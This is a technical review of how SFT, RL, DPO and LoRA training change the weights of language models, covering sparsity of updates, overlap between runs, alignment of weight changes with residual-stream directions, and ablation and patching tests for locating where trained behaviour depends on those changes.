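Zhu and colleagues repeated the count with a test suited to bf16 and found a wider range. RL left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for SFT. The lowest RL figures came from two long runs on varied tasks, and the highest from a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. A higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity, so Zhu and colleagues then asked whether RL changes the same weights each time.

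They compared five RL models that all started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but differed in data and training method. For each matrix in block 13, they divided the number of weights that two runs had both changed by the number that at least one of them had changed, and averaged the result over all pairs of runs. If two runs change shares p and q of a matrix independently, the expected overlap is

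pq / (p + q − pq)

| Matrix | Overlap between runs | Overlap expected by chance | Implied share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.580 | 0.430 | 60% |
| k | 0.580 | 0.413 | 58% |
| v | 0.597 | 0.467 | 64% |
| o | 0.552 | 0.373 | 54% |
| gate | 0.575 | 0.437 | 61% |
| up | 0.578 | 0.443 | 61% |
| down | 0.585 | 0.453 | 62% |

The last column is inferred from the chance values and is not reported by Zhu and colleagues. It assumes that all five runs changed the same share p of a matrix, so that the chance overlap is p/(2 − p). Across the whole model, the runs changed between 46% and 64% of the weights, but this variation matters little. Applying the same method to the whole-model figures gives an average of 54%, compared with a true average of 55%.

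The share of weights that changed therefore differs little between module types, at least in this block of one small model. It is highest in the value matrix and lowest in the attention output matrix, but RL may not have moved the value matrix farther, because the same updates change more weights in bf16 when the weights are smaller.

The overlap exceeds chance for every matrix. Mukherjee and colleagues also found above-chance overlap between two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed. The second run changed 60.5% of the weights that the first had changed, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlap was still more than twice the chance level.

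Zhu and colleagues also mapped how many of the five runs had changed each weight. The maps show bands instead of scattered points, along rows in q, k and v and along columns in o. Each row of q, k or v produces one of the numbers inside an attention head, and each column of o multiplies one of those numbers, so the bands correspond to particular coordinates within heads. In a separate run, the bands were visible after 240 steps and stayed in place up to step 1,200 while the number of changed weights grew. Llama and Mistral models have similar bands.

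The chance baseline treats every weight in a matrix as equally likely to change, but in bf16 a small weight changes visibly after a much smaller update than a large one. Because all five runs started from the same weights, the same small weights would have changed in most runs and the large ones in few, even if training had applied equal-sized updates to every weight. The overlap would then have exceeded chance. Bands could arise the same way wherever a whole row has small weights. Zhu and colleagues did find that the changed weights are small more often than chance would predict. A fairer baseline would compare each weight only with others of similar magnitude.

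### Why RL might favor some weights

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call the Three-Gate Theory. The first gate limits how far the weights move. RL makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, and common algorithms also clip large changes in probability. As a result, the model's output distribution changes little in one step. If K limits that change, measured as a KL divergence, then for small steps

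‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

where μ is a lower bound on how sharply the output distribution responds to movement in the directions the update uses.

The second gate determines the direction of the update. A pretrained matrix has a few strong directions, those with the largest singular values, and moving the weights along them would change the model's output a great deal. According to the theory, the limit on output change therefore steers RL toward directions where the output is less sensitive. SFT has no such limit and is trained to imitate outside answers, so it changes the strong directions more. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest updates and makes RL's tendency to update the less sensitive directions look like sparsity.

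The mathematics supports the first gate better than the second. Zhu and colleagues prove that no singular value can shift by more than the size of the update, and that a small update can rotate the strongest directions only slightly when their singular values are well separated from the rest. These bounds apply to any small update, including one from SFT. They show that small updates leave a matrix's main structure mostly intact, but evidence that RL avoids the strong directions has to come from experiments.

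In the checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues examined, RL left the singular values nearly unchanged and rotated the strongest directions very little, while SFT altered both much more. They saw the same stability in models trained with DPO and in RL agents that browse the web or use tools. However, they did not compare SFT and RL deltas of equal size, and a delta a hundred times larger would probably disturb a matrix more.

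RL changed fewer "principal weights" than expected by chance. These are the entries that are largest when a matrix is reconstructed from only its strongest directions. Principal weights tend to be large, and bf16 rounding hides small changes to large weights, so rounding may partly explain this result.

Zhu and colleagues avoided that problem by freezing different sets of weights while training the 1.5B model on mathematics. They averaged its scores on four benchmarks.

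| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the non-principal half worked better than training only the principal half, as the theory predicts. The set of non-principal or small weights also beat a random set of the same size. The gaps are only 0.9 to 1.6 points, so confirming them would take repeated runs. The random set came within about two points of full training, which suggests that RL can work with many different sets of weights.

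### What the rotation experiment tests

To test whether the pretrained weights themselves determine where RL makes changes, Zhu and colleagues rewrote some of them without changing what the model computes. Within an attention head, one can rotate the output of v by a matrix R and have o reverse the rotation:

(W_o Rᵀ)(R W_v) = W_o W_v

This changes the stored numbers in both matrices but not the head's output. Shuffling the heads the same way in all four attention matrices also leaves the output unchanged. The researchers rotated and shuffled layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base, rotated layer 25, and then ran RL. In those two layers, the positions of the changed weights overlapped with those from an ordinary run only at chance level, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers.

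This shows that which positions change depends on the particular numbers stored in the matrices. The model's initial function and the depth of the altered layers can't determine the pattern, because both stayed the same.

The overlap would fall even if RL had no preference for less sensitive directions, so the result does not establish the second gate as a cause, although Zhu and colleagues treat it as causal evidence. Under plain gradient descent, rotating a matrix by R also rotates its updates, so a change ΔW_v becomes R ΔW_v. The model would learn the same thing, and only the stored positions of the changes would differ. Adam does not preserve this relationship exactly because it scales each weight's update separately. The rotation also mixes large and small weights, so rounding hides changes in different places. With shuffled heads, the positions of the changes move because the heads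 have moved.

It would be more informative to undo the shuffle before comparing the runs. If the same heads and coordinates had changed in both, the pattern would depend on those heads and coordinates rather than on their positions in the matrix. For the rotated layers, one could rotate the 32-bit deltas back and check whether they point in the same directions as the deltas from the ordinary run.

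### Do SFT and RL change different layers?

The evidence on how much RL changes each layer comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied three released training recipes, each with an SFT stage followed by RL, and measured the Frobenius norm of the weight change in every layer. In both stages, the changes were largest in the middle layers, although the RL changes were distributed somewhat differently. In the middle and late layers, the RL changes were concentrated in fewer strong directions than the SFT changes.

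These results don't establish a difference in depth between SFT and RL. Both profiles peak in the middle layers, and the SFT profile differs from the one that Harada and Zhao found in text-only models. The profiles may also depend on which checkpoint is subtracted. Li and colleagues' formula subtracts the base model's weights from the trained model's. If they also used it for the RL checkpoints, the "RL" profile would mostly reflect SFT.

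Li and colleagues also tested whether the location of the RL changes matters. They divided each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds and copied different thirds from the RL model into the SFT model. Across the three recipes, copying the middle and late thirds improved text-only reasoning by 1 to 4 points and a score for combining visual information with reasoning by 3 to 5 points. Copying the early and middle thirds worked nearly as well, with gains of 0 to 4 points in text-only reasoning and 2 to 8 points in the combined visual and reasoning score. In one recipe, copying only the early third improved text-only reasoning by 19 points, more than any other combination.

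In another experiment, they repeated the RL stage of one recipe with a third of the layers frozen:

| Model | Text-only reasoning | Combining vision and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26 | 21 |
| RL on all layers | 34 | 29 |
| Early third frozen | 36 | 31 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 | 29 |
| Late third frozen | 34 | 27 |

RL seems able to achieve similar gains by changing different layers. When Li and colleagues froze the late third of the layers, RL still achieved its full gain in text-only reasoning and six of the eight points gained on the combined score. The scores are all whole numbers, which suggests tests of about 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may be noise. These results are too weak to support their conclusion that RL's gains depend on changes to the late layers.

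For text-only models, Mukherjee's results show that DPO and PRIME change a similar share of weights in nearly every layer, but not how much the weights in each layer change. The DPO or RL delta could therefore still grow toward the top layers, as the SFT delta does.

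## How attention and MLP matrices differ in the size and direction of their changes

In the small model that Zhu and colleagues examined, RL changed a similar share of the weights in all seven matrices of a layer, but that share doesn't measure how far the weights moved or in which directions. Published measurements of the size of the changes are often larger for the MLP, mostly because its matrices are larger. The changes differ more clearly in direction, between the matrices that read from the residual stream and those that write to it.

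### Gradient norms during fine-tuning

In *GradES*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five language models and froze each matrix once a measure of its gradient fell below a threshold. In layer 7 of Qwen3-0.6B, the gradients of the MLP matrices stayed two to three times as large as those of the attention projections throughout training. The up and down matrices had the largest gradients.

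The measure adds up the absolute values of all the gradient entries without dividing by their number. In this model, each MLP matrix has 3.1 million weights and the average attention projection has 1.6 million, so size alone would make the MLP total about twice as large. A typical gradient entry in the MLP would then be 1 to 1.5 times as large as one in attention. The curves may show adapter gradients instead of full ones, because the threshold drawn on them matches the one listed for LoRA training (0.0012, compared with 1.8 for full fine-tuning). At equal rank, an MLP adapter has 1.6 times as many parameters as the average attention adapter, so a typical MLP entry would be about 1.3 to 1.9 times as large.

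Matrix size also affects their finding that the attention projections reached the threshold two to three times sooner than the MLP matrices, with k and v first. All the matrices in a model share one threshold, so k and v, which are the smallest, would cross it first even if every gradient entry shrank at the same rate.

Gradients per parameter differ much more within attention. Ruscio and Thompson found that, on short passages of ordinary text, those of v and o were about 20 times as large as those of q and k in Llama-3.2-3B, and 6.5 times as large in Qwen2.5-3B. The weight changes described next show no such gap, which is unsurprising because Adam largely cancels the scale of a gradient.

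### Norms of the weight changes

Few papers report the norms of released deltas by module type. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) reports them for two medical models, each compared with the instruction-tuned model it came from. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) gives norms for Qwen3-4B after LoRA training in which it learned made-up facts by matching a teacher model's token probabilities. The last column below compares the RMS change of attention weights with that of MLP weights. A value of 1 means the two changes are equal.

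| Weight change | Attention's share of weights | Attention's share of squared change | Attention RMS ÷ MLP RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT to MedGemma-4B-IT | 16.7% | 35.0% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 12.6% | 12.2% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, rank-16 adapters | 26% | 22% | 0.90 |

The MLP accounts for most of the squared change in all three cases, but its weights moved clearly less than attention's in one case and about as far in the other two. These figures don't support a general rule that one block moves farther than the other. MedGemma is also unusual because its matrices changed by 24–37% of their starting norm, far more than in typical SFT.

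Whether MedGemma's down matrices changed a little or a lot depends on how the change is normalized. They contain 28% of the weights in the layers but account for only 9% of the squared change, and a typical down weight moved 57% as far as a typical gate or up weight. Relative to their starting norm, however, the down matrices changed by 37%, as much as q and k and more than gate (26%) or up (24%). Their relative change is large because the down weights were small to begin with.

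The attention changes in MedGemma are also more concentrated than the MLP changes. On average, the 32 strongest directions of each matrix's delta hold 10–14% of the squared change in the attention projections and 3–4% in the MLP matrices. Part of this difference comes from the matrices' shapes, since in random matrices of the same shapes the top 32 directions would hold about 5% in q and o, 8% in k and v, and 3% in the MLP. Compared with those random matrices, the q and o changes are roughly two and a half times as concentrated, the k changes somewhat less than twice, and the v and MLP changes only 1.2 to 1.5 times.

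For adapters, the natural baseline differs from the one for full fine-tuning. Tang and Yang's norms cover all 36 layers together:

| Matrix | Norm of the change | RMS change per weight | Norm ÷ √(output width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.95 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| k | 0.45 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.014 |
| v | 0.40 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.013 |
| o | 0.74 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015 |
| gate | 1.76 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.018 |
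| up | 1.61 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.016 |
| down | 0.81 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.016 |

The raw norm for gate is 4.4 times the norm for v. Most of that gap comes from how LoRA works. B starts at zero, and the usual random initialization gives the rows of A about the same length in every matrix. If Adam then moves the entries of B by similar amounts in every matrix, the norm of BA grows with the square root of the output width. Dividing by that square root brings all seven values within a factor of 1.4 of each other. Ranking module types by raw adapter norm would therefore mostly rank them by output width.

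Which attention projections change most also varies between models. Erol, Hariprashad and colleagues (2026), in *TopoTuner*, measured how much fine-tuning rearranged the rows of each projection relative to one another in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base, and they conclude that no single rule holds across models.

### The gradient as a sum of outer products

The directions of a weight change depend on how backpropagation computes the gradient. Suppose a matrix W maps the input vector a_t of token t to the output y_t = W·a_t. Let δ_t be the upstream gradient, meaning the slope of the loss L with respect to each entry of y_t. The weight W_ij multiplies entry j of the input and adds the result to entry i of the output, so by the chain rule its gradient from this token is δ_t,i · a_t,j. Collecting all the entries gives the outer product δ_t a_tᵀ, and summing over tokens gives

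∂L/∂W = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

For example, if a = (3, 0, 1) and δ = (1, −2), the gradient has the rows (3, 0, 1) and (−6, 0, −2). Both rows are multiples of a, and all three columns are multiples of δ. With many tokens, each row is a weighted sum of the input vectors, and each column is a weighted sum of the upstream gradients. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) uses the same identity to show that the gradient from n tokens has rank at most n.

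The residual stream enters this product on different sides for different matrices. The q, k, v, gate and up matrices read from the stream, so a_t is the stream vector after normalization, and the rows of their gradients are sums of these vectors. The o and down matrices write to the stream, so their outputs y_t and the upstream gradients δ_t are in the stream's coordinates, and the columns of their gradients are sums of the δ_t.

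Katz and colleagues call the way an update changes a two-matrix MLP "imprint and shift". The update adds copies of the current input to the first matrix or subtracts them, which changes how strongly the hidden units respond to similar inputs later. It also shifts the output of the second matrix toward the desired token. In one example, they edit a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The first matrix's gradient corresponds to the word "team", which reflects the input, and the second matrix's gradient reflects the new answer.

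Stream vectors lie disproportionately along a few directions. In OLMo 2 1B, Ruscio and Thompson found that 50 of the 2,048 directions held 30–42% of the squared length of the attention inputs, compared with 2.4% if all directions were equal. This was true for ordinary text, SFT data and preference data. The main input directions also stay similar through post-training, so the gradients of q and k should favor much the same directions whatever the training objective.

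The upstream gradients depend more on the objective and on the model's current errors. In next-token training, the gradient just before the output vocabulary matrix W_U is

W_Uᵀ (p − e_y)

where p contains the predicted probabilities and e_y has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. Later layers transform this vector on its way back to the o and down matrices of earlier layers. Its direction there has to be measured.

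### Relative subspace fraction

To compare such directions across models, Ruscio and Thompson choose k reference directions in the residual stream and calculate how much of a weight change lies along them. Let Π be the projection that keeps the component of a vector along those directions and removes the rest. The fraction of the squared change along them is

f = ‖ΔW·Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for a matrix that reads from the stream

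f = ‖Π·ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖² for a matrix that writes to it

A change with random orientation would on average have the fraction k/d, where d is the width of the stream. The relative subspace fraction (RSF) divides by this baseline:

RSF = f / (k/d)

With k = 50 and d = 4,096, the baseline is 1.22%, so an RSF of 2 means that 2.44% of the squared change lies along the reference directions. Multiplying ΔW by a constant leaves the RSF unchanged, so the measure is independent of the size of the change.

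Ruscio and Thompson use two main sets of 50 directions. The input directions, estimated for each layer from Wikipedia text, are those along which the layer's inputs vary most. The prediction directions are those that the output vocabulary matrix amplifies most, so a vector of a given length has the strongest effect on the token scores when it points along them.

The comparison covered 14 post-trained checkpoints and their seven base models, which came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. The checkpoints had gone through SFT, DPO or ORPO (a preference method that needs no reference model). The figures are averages over layers and checkpoints.

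| Matrices | RSF in input directions | RSF in prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| q and k | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| v, gate and up (12 comparisons) | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| o and down | 1.28 | 1.10 |

The q and k changes tend to lie along the input directions, as expected from the outer product. The v, gate and up matrices take the same kind of vector as input, but the effect is weaker in them. Within the MLP, it is stronger in gate than in up in 10 of 12 comparisons. The o and down changes are close to randomly aligned with the prediction directions, although slightly more of them lies along the input directions.

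For q and k, the input score was higher than the prediction score in all 14 comparisons, though the input score ranged from 1.22 to 3.14. The comparisons are not independent. For example, Tülu 3 appears once after SFT and once after DPO, and both deltas consist almost entirely of the SFT change. It is fairer to count each of the seven base models once. The input score was higher for all seven, which would happen by chance once in 128 times.

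The score depends on the text used to estimate the input directions. For Mistral-7B's SFT delta, the q and k score was 2.2 with Wikipedia text and 3.3 with assistant conversations. The conversations are probably more similar to the SFT data, so the Wikipedia figures may understate how closely the changes follow the training inputs.

In OLMo 2, the changes SFT made to the q and k matrices had an RSF of 8.6 in the strongest directions of those matrices' starting weights, compared with 2.0 in the input directions. The changes to the o and down matrices had an RSF of 4.2 in the strongest directions of their starting weights. SFT therefore changes the main directions of these matrices, which fits the contrast with RL that Zhu and colleagues describe.

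### How Adam weakens the inherited directions

A score of 2.08 is small considering how concentrated the inputs are. Ruscio and Thompson examined a layer about two-thirds of the way up in six released checkpoints. The 50 input directions accounted for 43–61% of the variance in the layer's inputs but only 1.6–4.0% of the squared change in q and k.

Short training runs on Pythia-410M, a small open model, suggest that the optimizer is one cause. During SFT, the raw gradients of q and k had an RSF of 7.6 in the input directions, but Adam's steps had an RSF of only 3.1. Summing the gradients, as plain gradient descent would, gave 7.4. If one coordinate of the input is usually large, all the gradients in the corresponding column of the matrix are large, and Adam scales them down. This removes part of the concentration that came from the inputs.

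Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the pairing of inputs and upstream gradients matters. When they shuffled the inputs among tokens before forming the outer products, the RSF only rose from 7.6 to 7.9. The inputs therefore determine how strongly the gradient is weighted toward these directions, regardless of how they are paired with upstream gradients.

Different tokens' contributions to the q and k gradient mostly cancel. The norm of the summed gradient was only 6–9% of what it would have been if all the contributions had pointed the same way. The cancellation was equally strong inside and outside the input directions, so it reduces the size of the gradient without changing the share that lies in those directions.

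### Continued pretraining gives the same pattern

To find out whether the pattern is specific to post-training, Ruscio and Thompson gave the final Pythia-410M checkpoint 64 steps of SFT. They then trained three versions of the resulting model for 128 steps each, one with continued pretraining on Wikipedia text, one with SFT and one with DPO. They used the same optimizer, learning rate and batch size for all three, and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

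| Training | q and k, input directions | q and k, prediction directions | o and down, input directions | o and down, prediction directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 6.91 | 1.41 | 1.82 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.42 |

All three objectives produced q and k changes that strongly favor the input directions and o and down changes that only weakly favor the prediction directions. The higher q and k score for continued pretraining may come from the test, because Wikipedia text supplied both the training data and the input directions. The DPO run learned almost no preference, widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers on only 46–55% of held-out pairs. The pattern in its weight changes can therefore hardly reflect a learned preference, which agrees with Altaf's experiment on swapped preference pairs.

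Pythia's scores are not directly comparable with those of the larger models because its residual stream has only 1,024 dimensions. Fifty directions therefore make up 4.9% of the space, and a score of 3.52 corresponds to 17% of the squared change.

The same pattern appears in the model's original pretraining. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000, the q and k changes had an average RSF of 3.30 in the input directions, but the value was 5.04 for q and only 1.57 for k. A combined result for q and k can therefore depend mainly on one of them.

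### Why the writing matrices miss the prediction directions

The gradients of o and down have structure, even though the two matrices have low prediction scores. In OLMo 2 1B, 50 directions held 43–59% of the variance in the upstream gradients during SFT and DPO. These directions overlapped with the prediction directions by only 0.026–0.035, where identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0.024.

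The overlap was much larger early in pretraining. In Pythia-410M, it started near the random level of 0.049, rose to 0.242 by step 1,000 and then fell to 0.105 by the end. The RSF of the full o and down matrices, not of their deltas, peaked at 2.52 at the same step and ended at 1.30. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that these matrices acquire their relation to the token scores early and that later training, whatever its objective, changes them mostly in other directions.

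Their result for E5-Mistral-7B, a text-embedding model trained after pretraining to give related texts similar vectors, limits that conclusion. Its o and down changes scored 1.71 in the prediction directions, compared with a maximum of 1.21 among the 14 post-trained checkpoints, so an objective applied late can still move these matrices toward those directions. The evidence on early pretraining also comes mainly from small models, although OLMo 2 1B and the 7B model Amber show a similar rise and fall in their weights.

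### What the directions say about useful matrices

A small part of a matrix can have a large effect on the model's output. Ruscio and Thompson calculated one direction from the output vectors of a set of target words, such as the names of capitals, then halved the component of every o and down matrix along that direction. In six of eight post-trained checkpoints, this lowered the average log-probability of the targets by 1.9 to 2.8, dividing their probability by about 7 to 17. In Pythia-410M, the drop was about 4, while random edits of the same norm lowered the log-probability by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average. The share of a weight change that lies in some set of directions is therefore a poor guide to how much that part affects behavior.

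Changing strongly along their input directions also doesn't make q and k the best matrices to adapt. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on q and k only, on o and down only, or on v and the MLP's input matrices only, with the same number of parameters each time. All three groups could learn the SFT data, though q and k did somewhat worse than the other two. They conclude that the RSF shows where training places its updates when all the matrices are free to change, not which matrices can carry the new behavior. The comparison used two seeds and measured loss on held-out SFT data and on Wikipedia text, but not task performance, so the adapted models may still behave differently.

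## How to test which changes the trained behaviour depends on

A large weight change can have no effect. Attention weights depend only on the differences between a query's scores for different tokens, so if post-training changes the query projection in a way that raises all of those scores equally, the softmax cancels the change. A small weight change can also have a large effect. When two candidate next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in their scores can change which one the model outputs, and that token influences all the text generated after it.

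Norms can't distinguish these cases, but experiments on the model can. Four are common:

| Test | Procedure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | Restore the starting weights in one group of matrices | Whether the trained model needs that group's change |
| Keep | Apply the delta in one group only | Whether that group's change is enough by itself |
| Patch | Swap a block's output between two models during a run | Whether the effect passes through that block |
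| Freeze and retrain | Repeat the training with only one group allowed to change | Whether that group can learn the behavior |

### Undoing part of a delta, or keeping only part

The undo and keep tests need no further training. The steps are:

1. Divide the matrices into groups, such as layers or module types, before looking at any results.
2. Score the starting model and the trained model on the behavior of interest, and on abilities that should stay the same.
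3. For each group, copy the starting weights back into the trained model and score it again. With adapters, this just means switching off the group's adapters.
4. For each group, add its delta alone to the starting model and score that.
5. Repeat with random groups of the same size as a control.

The test should restore the starting weights instead of setting the matrices to zero. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) point out in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* that restoring a component measures the benefit of fine-tuning it, while zeroing it measures the harm done by destroying it.

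If there are only two groups, A and B, undoing A gives the same model as keeping only B, so four scores cover both tests. The numbers below are invented.

| Deltas present | Score if A and B are redundant | Score if A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| A only | 60 | 20 |
| B only | 60 | 20 |
| A and B | 62 | 60 |

In the redundant case, undoing either group costs only 2 points, so the undo test suggests that neither matters. Yet either one alone provides 40 of the 42 points gained. In the other case, undoing either group costs the whole gain, and keeping either one alone achieves nothing. The interaction between the groups is

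s(A and B) − s(A) − s(B) + s(none)

This is −38 in the redundant case and +40 in the other. A value of zero means the two effects add up. Testing every combination of 32 layers would take over four billion models, so researchers usually test single layers or runs of neighboring layers. They can therefore miss redundancy between distant layers.

A partly restored model also has a combination of weights that no training run produced. The remaining deltas developed alongside the ones the test removes, so a drop in the score may come partly from their mismatch with the restored weights.

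### Removing rank-1 adapters from a reasoning model

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added a rank-1 adapter to each of the seven matrices in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The 448 adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but on three benchmarks they achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

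The researchers first switched off one adapter at a time and measured the KL divergence between the new token probabilities and those of the intact adapted model. Adapters in the middle-to-late layers had the largest effects, particularly in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62. Gate adapters had the largest average effect. KL divergence measures any change in the output, whether or not it affects the answer, so these results don't show which adapters made the model more accurate.

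The effect on accuracy was measured by switching off either all the attention adapters or all the MLP adapters at once, then testing the model on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), MATH500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

| Adapters left on | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| Attention only | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |
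| MLP only | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| All | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| *Full fine-tuning, for comparison* | 60.0% | 92.2% | 59.1% |

Removing the MLP adapters lowered scores on AIME and MATH500 far more than removing the attention adapters did. On MATH500, the MLP adapters alone added 6.6 points and the attention adapters alone added 1.0, which sum to the 7.6 points added by all the adapters together.

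On GPQA-Diamond, by contrast, more than half of the improvement requires both sets of adapters. The MLP adapters alone gain 2.5 points and the attention adapters alone gain 1.5, but together they gain 9.1. The model with only MLP adapters answers just two more of the 198 questions correctly than the model with only attention adapters. On AIME, which has 30 questions, the model with only attention adapters answers three fewer correctly than the starting model. That may be noise, or it may be a mismatch, because these adapters were trained to work with the MLP adapters. It doesn't show that training attention adapters alone would make the model worse.

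In this model, the MLP adapters also have three times as many parameters as the attention adapters (98,304 versus 32,768 per layer at rank 1). The experiment therefore shows which adapters the model relies on, but not which block makes better use of a given number of parameters.

### Removing and keeping layers in a ranking model

Perlman and colleagues applied both tests to RankLLaMA-7B, a version of Llama 2 7B trained with rank-32 adapters to score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They restored the attention weights in single heads, single layers or windows of neighboring layers, and always left the MLP adapters on.

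The model ranked 100 passages, one of them relevant, for each of 50 queries. With one relevant passage, the ranking score, NDCG, is 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is that passage's position, so first place scores 1 and third place scores 0.5. The base model averaged 0.199, close to the 0.21 expected from a random order, and the fine-tuned model averaged 0.911.

Undoing the attention changes lowered the score most in layers 10–18, apart from an isolated effect at layer 29. The window with the largest drop was layers 13–18. When only one six-layer window kept its attention changes, windows within layers 10–18 scored more than 0.4 above the base model, over half of the full gain of 0.712. Some other regions raised the score when kept alone but lowered it only slightly when undone, which suggests redundancy.

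The test that keeps only a window of attention adapters exaggerates their effect. It compares models that have all their MLP adapters with the base model, which has no adapters. The MLP adapters therefore account for part of the 0.4 gain. This could also explain why keeping attention adapters in a single layer gave nearly the same gain for almost every layer. A better baseline would be a model with all the MLP adapters on and all the attention adapters off.

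The undo results don't have this problem, because they compare each model with the fully fine-tuned one. The main pattern also appeared in a second RankLLaMA model, trained on whole documents, whose most important layers were roughly 7–16. But both models come from the same base, and the incorrect passages were random, which makes ranking easier than in a real search.

Undo tests can also separate the layers that cause a behavior from those where it becomes visible. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. When they trained such an "oracle" on a model that was hiding a secret word, the oracle became worse at naming that word. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that the word became less accessible mainly in the late layers. But removing the oracle's LoRA changes from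 layers 18–23 restored the word's probability most, while removing them from the final layers had no consistent benefit.

Removing the changes from early layers didn't restore the word's probability and sometimes lowered it. The removal may have failed to help partly because the researchers inserted the other model's vectors at layer 18, so earlier layers never processed them.

### Patching outputs between models

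A patch test changes intermediate results instead of weights:

1. Run the starting model on a text and record the output of one block at every token.
2. Run the trained model on the same text, but replace that block's output with the recorded one.
3. Let all later layers recompute their outputs, then measure how the token probabilities change.
4. Repeat in the other direction, inserting the trained model's output into the starting model.

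Patching requires both models to process the same tokens, so it works better on fixed texts than on long answers, where the models' outputs soon differ.

How to interpret a patch's effect also depends on what the patch replaces. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) replaced the entire residual stream after one layer of Llama-3.2-1B with the stream from its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect on the preference was concentrated around layer 8 of 16. The weights responsible may be in lower layers, because the stream also carries the effects of those layers.

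The small effect in the late layers is also odd, because replacing the residual stream after the last layer with the tuned model's should almost reproduce the tuned model. If that patch barely changes the preference, the tuned model's own preference must be close to the base model's, and the peak in the middle layers comes from a hybrid that behaves like neither model. Patching the output of a single attention or MLP block is more precise than patching the whole stream.

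### When the effect passes through unchanged weights

Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, trained rank-8 adapters on only the q, k and v matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets (English instructions, Chinese instructions, programming tasks and the Dolly instruction set). They intervened on one attention or MLP block at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's top token changed. On average, MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the total change and attention blocks for 41.6%.

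None of the MLP weights had changed, so undoing weight changes there would have no effect. The adapters altered what attention wrote to the residual stream, and the MLP blocks then responded to different inputs. The effect of training can therefore pass through blocks whose weights did not change.

However, the 58.4% figure is weak evidence about the adapters, because the MLP's share was already 56–60% on three of the datasets in the same model without adapters. The original measurement apparently reflects how much the model depends on its MLP blocks in general.

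In a separate, more direct test of the adapters' effect, Zuo and colleagues recorded each block's output with all adapters off, then inserted it into a run with the adapters on. The MLP's share was 62–64%, about four to six points above the reference without adapters. Even this gap is hard to interpret, because the reference must come from a different kind of intervention. Without adapters, this replacement would swap each output for an identical one and change nothing.

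Percentages like these can also count the same effect more than once. Suppose an attention adapter raises a token's probability by 10 points, 4 of them directly and 6 by changing the input to the next MLP block. Replacing the attention output removes all 10 points, and replacing the MLP output removes 6. The measured effects total 16 points, which gives the MLP a 37.5% share even though the whole effect began in attention. In a deep network, the same change can pass through many MLP blocks and be counted at each one, so a high MLP share is not a reason to move the adapters there.

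To compare the attention projections, the researchers switched off the q, k and v adapters one at a time. The v adapters accounted for about 46% of the combined effect, and q and k for about 27% each. At equal rank, v has 27% of the adapter parameters in this model and q has 47%, so the v adapters had more effect per parameter.

### Freezing parts of the model and retraining

Training one group of matrices while freezing the rest shows what that group can learn, including behaviour that ordinary training might have placed elsewhere. Each run should start from the same checkpoint and use the same data. The learning rate needs tuning for each group, because a rate that suits the whole model may be too low for a few layers. Useful comparisons are full training and training random groups with the same number of trainable parameters, each repeated with several seeds.

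This test often points to earlier layers than the SFT deltas would suggest. *DiaBlo* (2025), which trains only diagonal blocks of each matrix, adapted eight layers of Llama-3-8B at a time for grade-school math. Accuracy was 60.7% when training layers 0–7, 58.9% for layers 8–15, 40.5% for layers 16–23 and 31.6% for layers 24–31.

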